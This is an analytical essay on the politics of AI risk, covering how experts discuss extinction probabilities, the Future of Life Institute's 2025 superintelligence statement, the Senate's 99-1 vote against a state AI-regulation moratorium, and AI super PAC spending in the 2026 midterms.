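Experts who keep quiet about extinction risk can mislead people without lying. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats the difficulty of talking about existential risk as a danger in itself, because a society cannot assess a threat together if researchers are uncomfortable saying what they think. It cites an argument that climate scientists may understate their estimates to avoid looking alarmist. If everyone worried about extinction talked about jobs instead, officials could reasonably conclude that hardly any experts were worried about it.

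Campaigners who speak plainly about extinction should also be honest about its likelihood, so someone who puts the risk at 5% or 10% should give that figure even if a higher one would be more persuasive. Scher and colleagues, who think the danger is much greater, argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be unacceptable, because governments already impose strict rules on nuclear plants for risks hundreds of times less likely. People who doubt that everyone will die can honestly make the same argument.

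### The superintelligence statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supported it. The institute says almost 65,000 people signed.

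The signatories were politically diverse. They included the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who had worked for Barack Obama and Joe Biden. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) also mentions evangelical Christian leaders, and Gizmodo adds the Pope's adviser on AI. But the institute's summary mentions seven former members of Congress and no sitting ones, and people who have left office risk little by signing next to an opponent.

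Fear of extinction was one of several reasons to sign the statement. The organisers' list of concerns ran from people becoming economically obsolete, through lost freedom, dignity and control, to "potential human extinction". In comments that The Daily Beast collected, one signatory stressed that the developers themselves see a significant chance of extinction, while Prince Harry wrote that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it". The signatory who cited the developers also denied that the statement was a ban "in the usual sense", although the organisers and the press called it one.

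That looseness probably helped to assemble the coalition, but it makes the signatures weak evidence of a shared fear. In March 2023, an earlier letter from the institute asked for a six-month pause in AI training, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) notes that Silicon Valley did not heed it. People's actions are better evidence when they have something to lose. Bannon was still calling for federal action in September 2026, while Trump was telling supporters that the danger was a hoax.

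### The 99 to 1 vote

The most lopsided vote on AI in Congress, 99 to 1 in the Senate on 1 July 2025, had almost nothing to do with extinction. It removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that Republican leaders had put into Trump's tax and spending bill. Under the moratorium, states that kept enforcing their AI laws risked losing federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Microsoft, Meta and the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported the measure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

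The opponents had very different reasons, and almost all of them concerned present harms or the rights of states:

| Who | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|
| Maria Cantwell, Democrat | State laws against robocalls and deepfakes, and consumer protection |
| Ed Markey, Democrat | Children, local communities and the profits of "Big Tech billionaires" |
| Marsha Blackburn, Republican | Children, creators and conservatives |
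| Other Republican dissenters | Deepfakes, jobs and states' rights |
| Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group | Children and families |

Marjorie Taylor Greene, a House Republican, came closest to talking about extinction. The Markup (2025) quotes her celebrating that federalism had survived and that humans were "safe for now".

The tally also exaggerates the agreement. Republicans had a slim majority and Democrats were united, so a few Republican defections were enough to defeat the measure. Inside Privacy reports that Blackburn had negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws, and that she joined Cantwell's amendment only after the deal collapsed. Many of the 99 may have preferred a weaker moratorium to none, but supporters had little reason to vote for it once it was certain to lose.

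The coalition had agreed to keep the states free to regulate AI, which is much easier than agreeing on what the rules should be. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell looked forward to a federal framework that would accelerate American leadership in AI, which is close to the opposite of a slowdown. The result also did not hold. Sanders and Schneier write that in December, Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulated AI and withhold funds from them.

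Still, people worried about extinction gained from the vote, because a moratorium could have blocked state laws on catastrophic risk too. The vote is the best example of relying on other concerns, because it protected states' power to pass such laws without persuading any senator that they were needed.

### Rival money in the midterms

AI groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Gage, using a different tracker, counts $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from groups close to the industry and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules. The money went through super PACs, committees that can spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

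| Network | Who pays or runs it | Aim | Competitive general-election races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | Light national rules that override state laws | Lost all three that Gage lists |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Binding safety rules, with support in both parties | Its Democrats won, and its Republicans mostly lost |
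| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees, teachers' unions | Make the industry's money politically toxic | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | Punish candidates allied with the industry | All six candidates it opposed lost |

These results are weak evidence of how voters feel about AI, because they are mostly what any group would have seen in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together both opposed the Ohio Republican Jon Husted, so the eleven defeats among the candidates they opposed involved only ten people, nine of them Republicans. If each of those nine had an 80% chance of losing anyway, there was about a one in eight chance that all nine would lose. A national swing makes nine losses more likely still, because it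 affects every race.

Public First's results also can't show whether its message worked better with one party than the other. Apart from Pete Ricketts in Nebraska, the Republicans it backed lost, but it was a bad year for Republicans. Still, backing them did not produce a group of Republicans who owed their seats to AI safety money, which was a large part of the aim.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. The two biggest networks spent $21.3 million on the candidacy of Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety bill, with Public First supporting him and Leading the Future opposing him. That was over two-fifths of their primary spending, judging by the filings analysed in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also supported regulation and campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) quotes Lasher's stated concerns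 as "our kids, our jobs, our environment".

Many voters never learned that the money was about AI. Both networks ran adverts that didn't mention it, as The Texas Tribune (2026) found in Texas. This is normal for single-issue groups, which use whatever issues will help their candidate win, but it made the elections a poor test of any message about AI.

Candidates who raised AI seldom talked about human survival. *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) collects victory speeches in which Sherrod Brown of Ohio told supporters, "I do not work for data centers," and Annie Andrews of South Carolina promised that local people would make decisions instead of billionaires and data-centre companies. Tech Oversight found adverts about technology companies from 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones. Its search terms covered data centres, surveillance and children's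 safety online, so it could have missed adverts that warned only about extinction, but there is little sign that many such adverts ran.

That ratio of more than four to one matters for any campaign that needs Republican support. A Republican viewer in a close race mostly saw Democrats accusing the Republican candidate of serving the technology industry, and the climate research suggests that people move away from causes they associate with the other party. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together welcome the association. Gage says they want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry. Public First wants both parties to own the issue. Campaign trackers list all three groups as "pro-safety", but each victory for the first two probably makes Public First's job harder.
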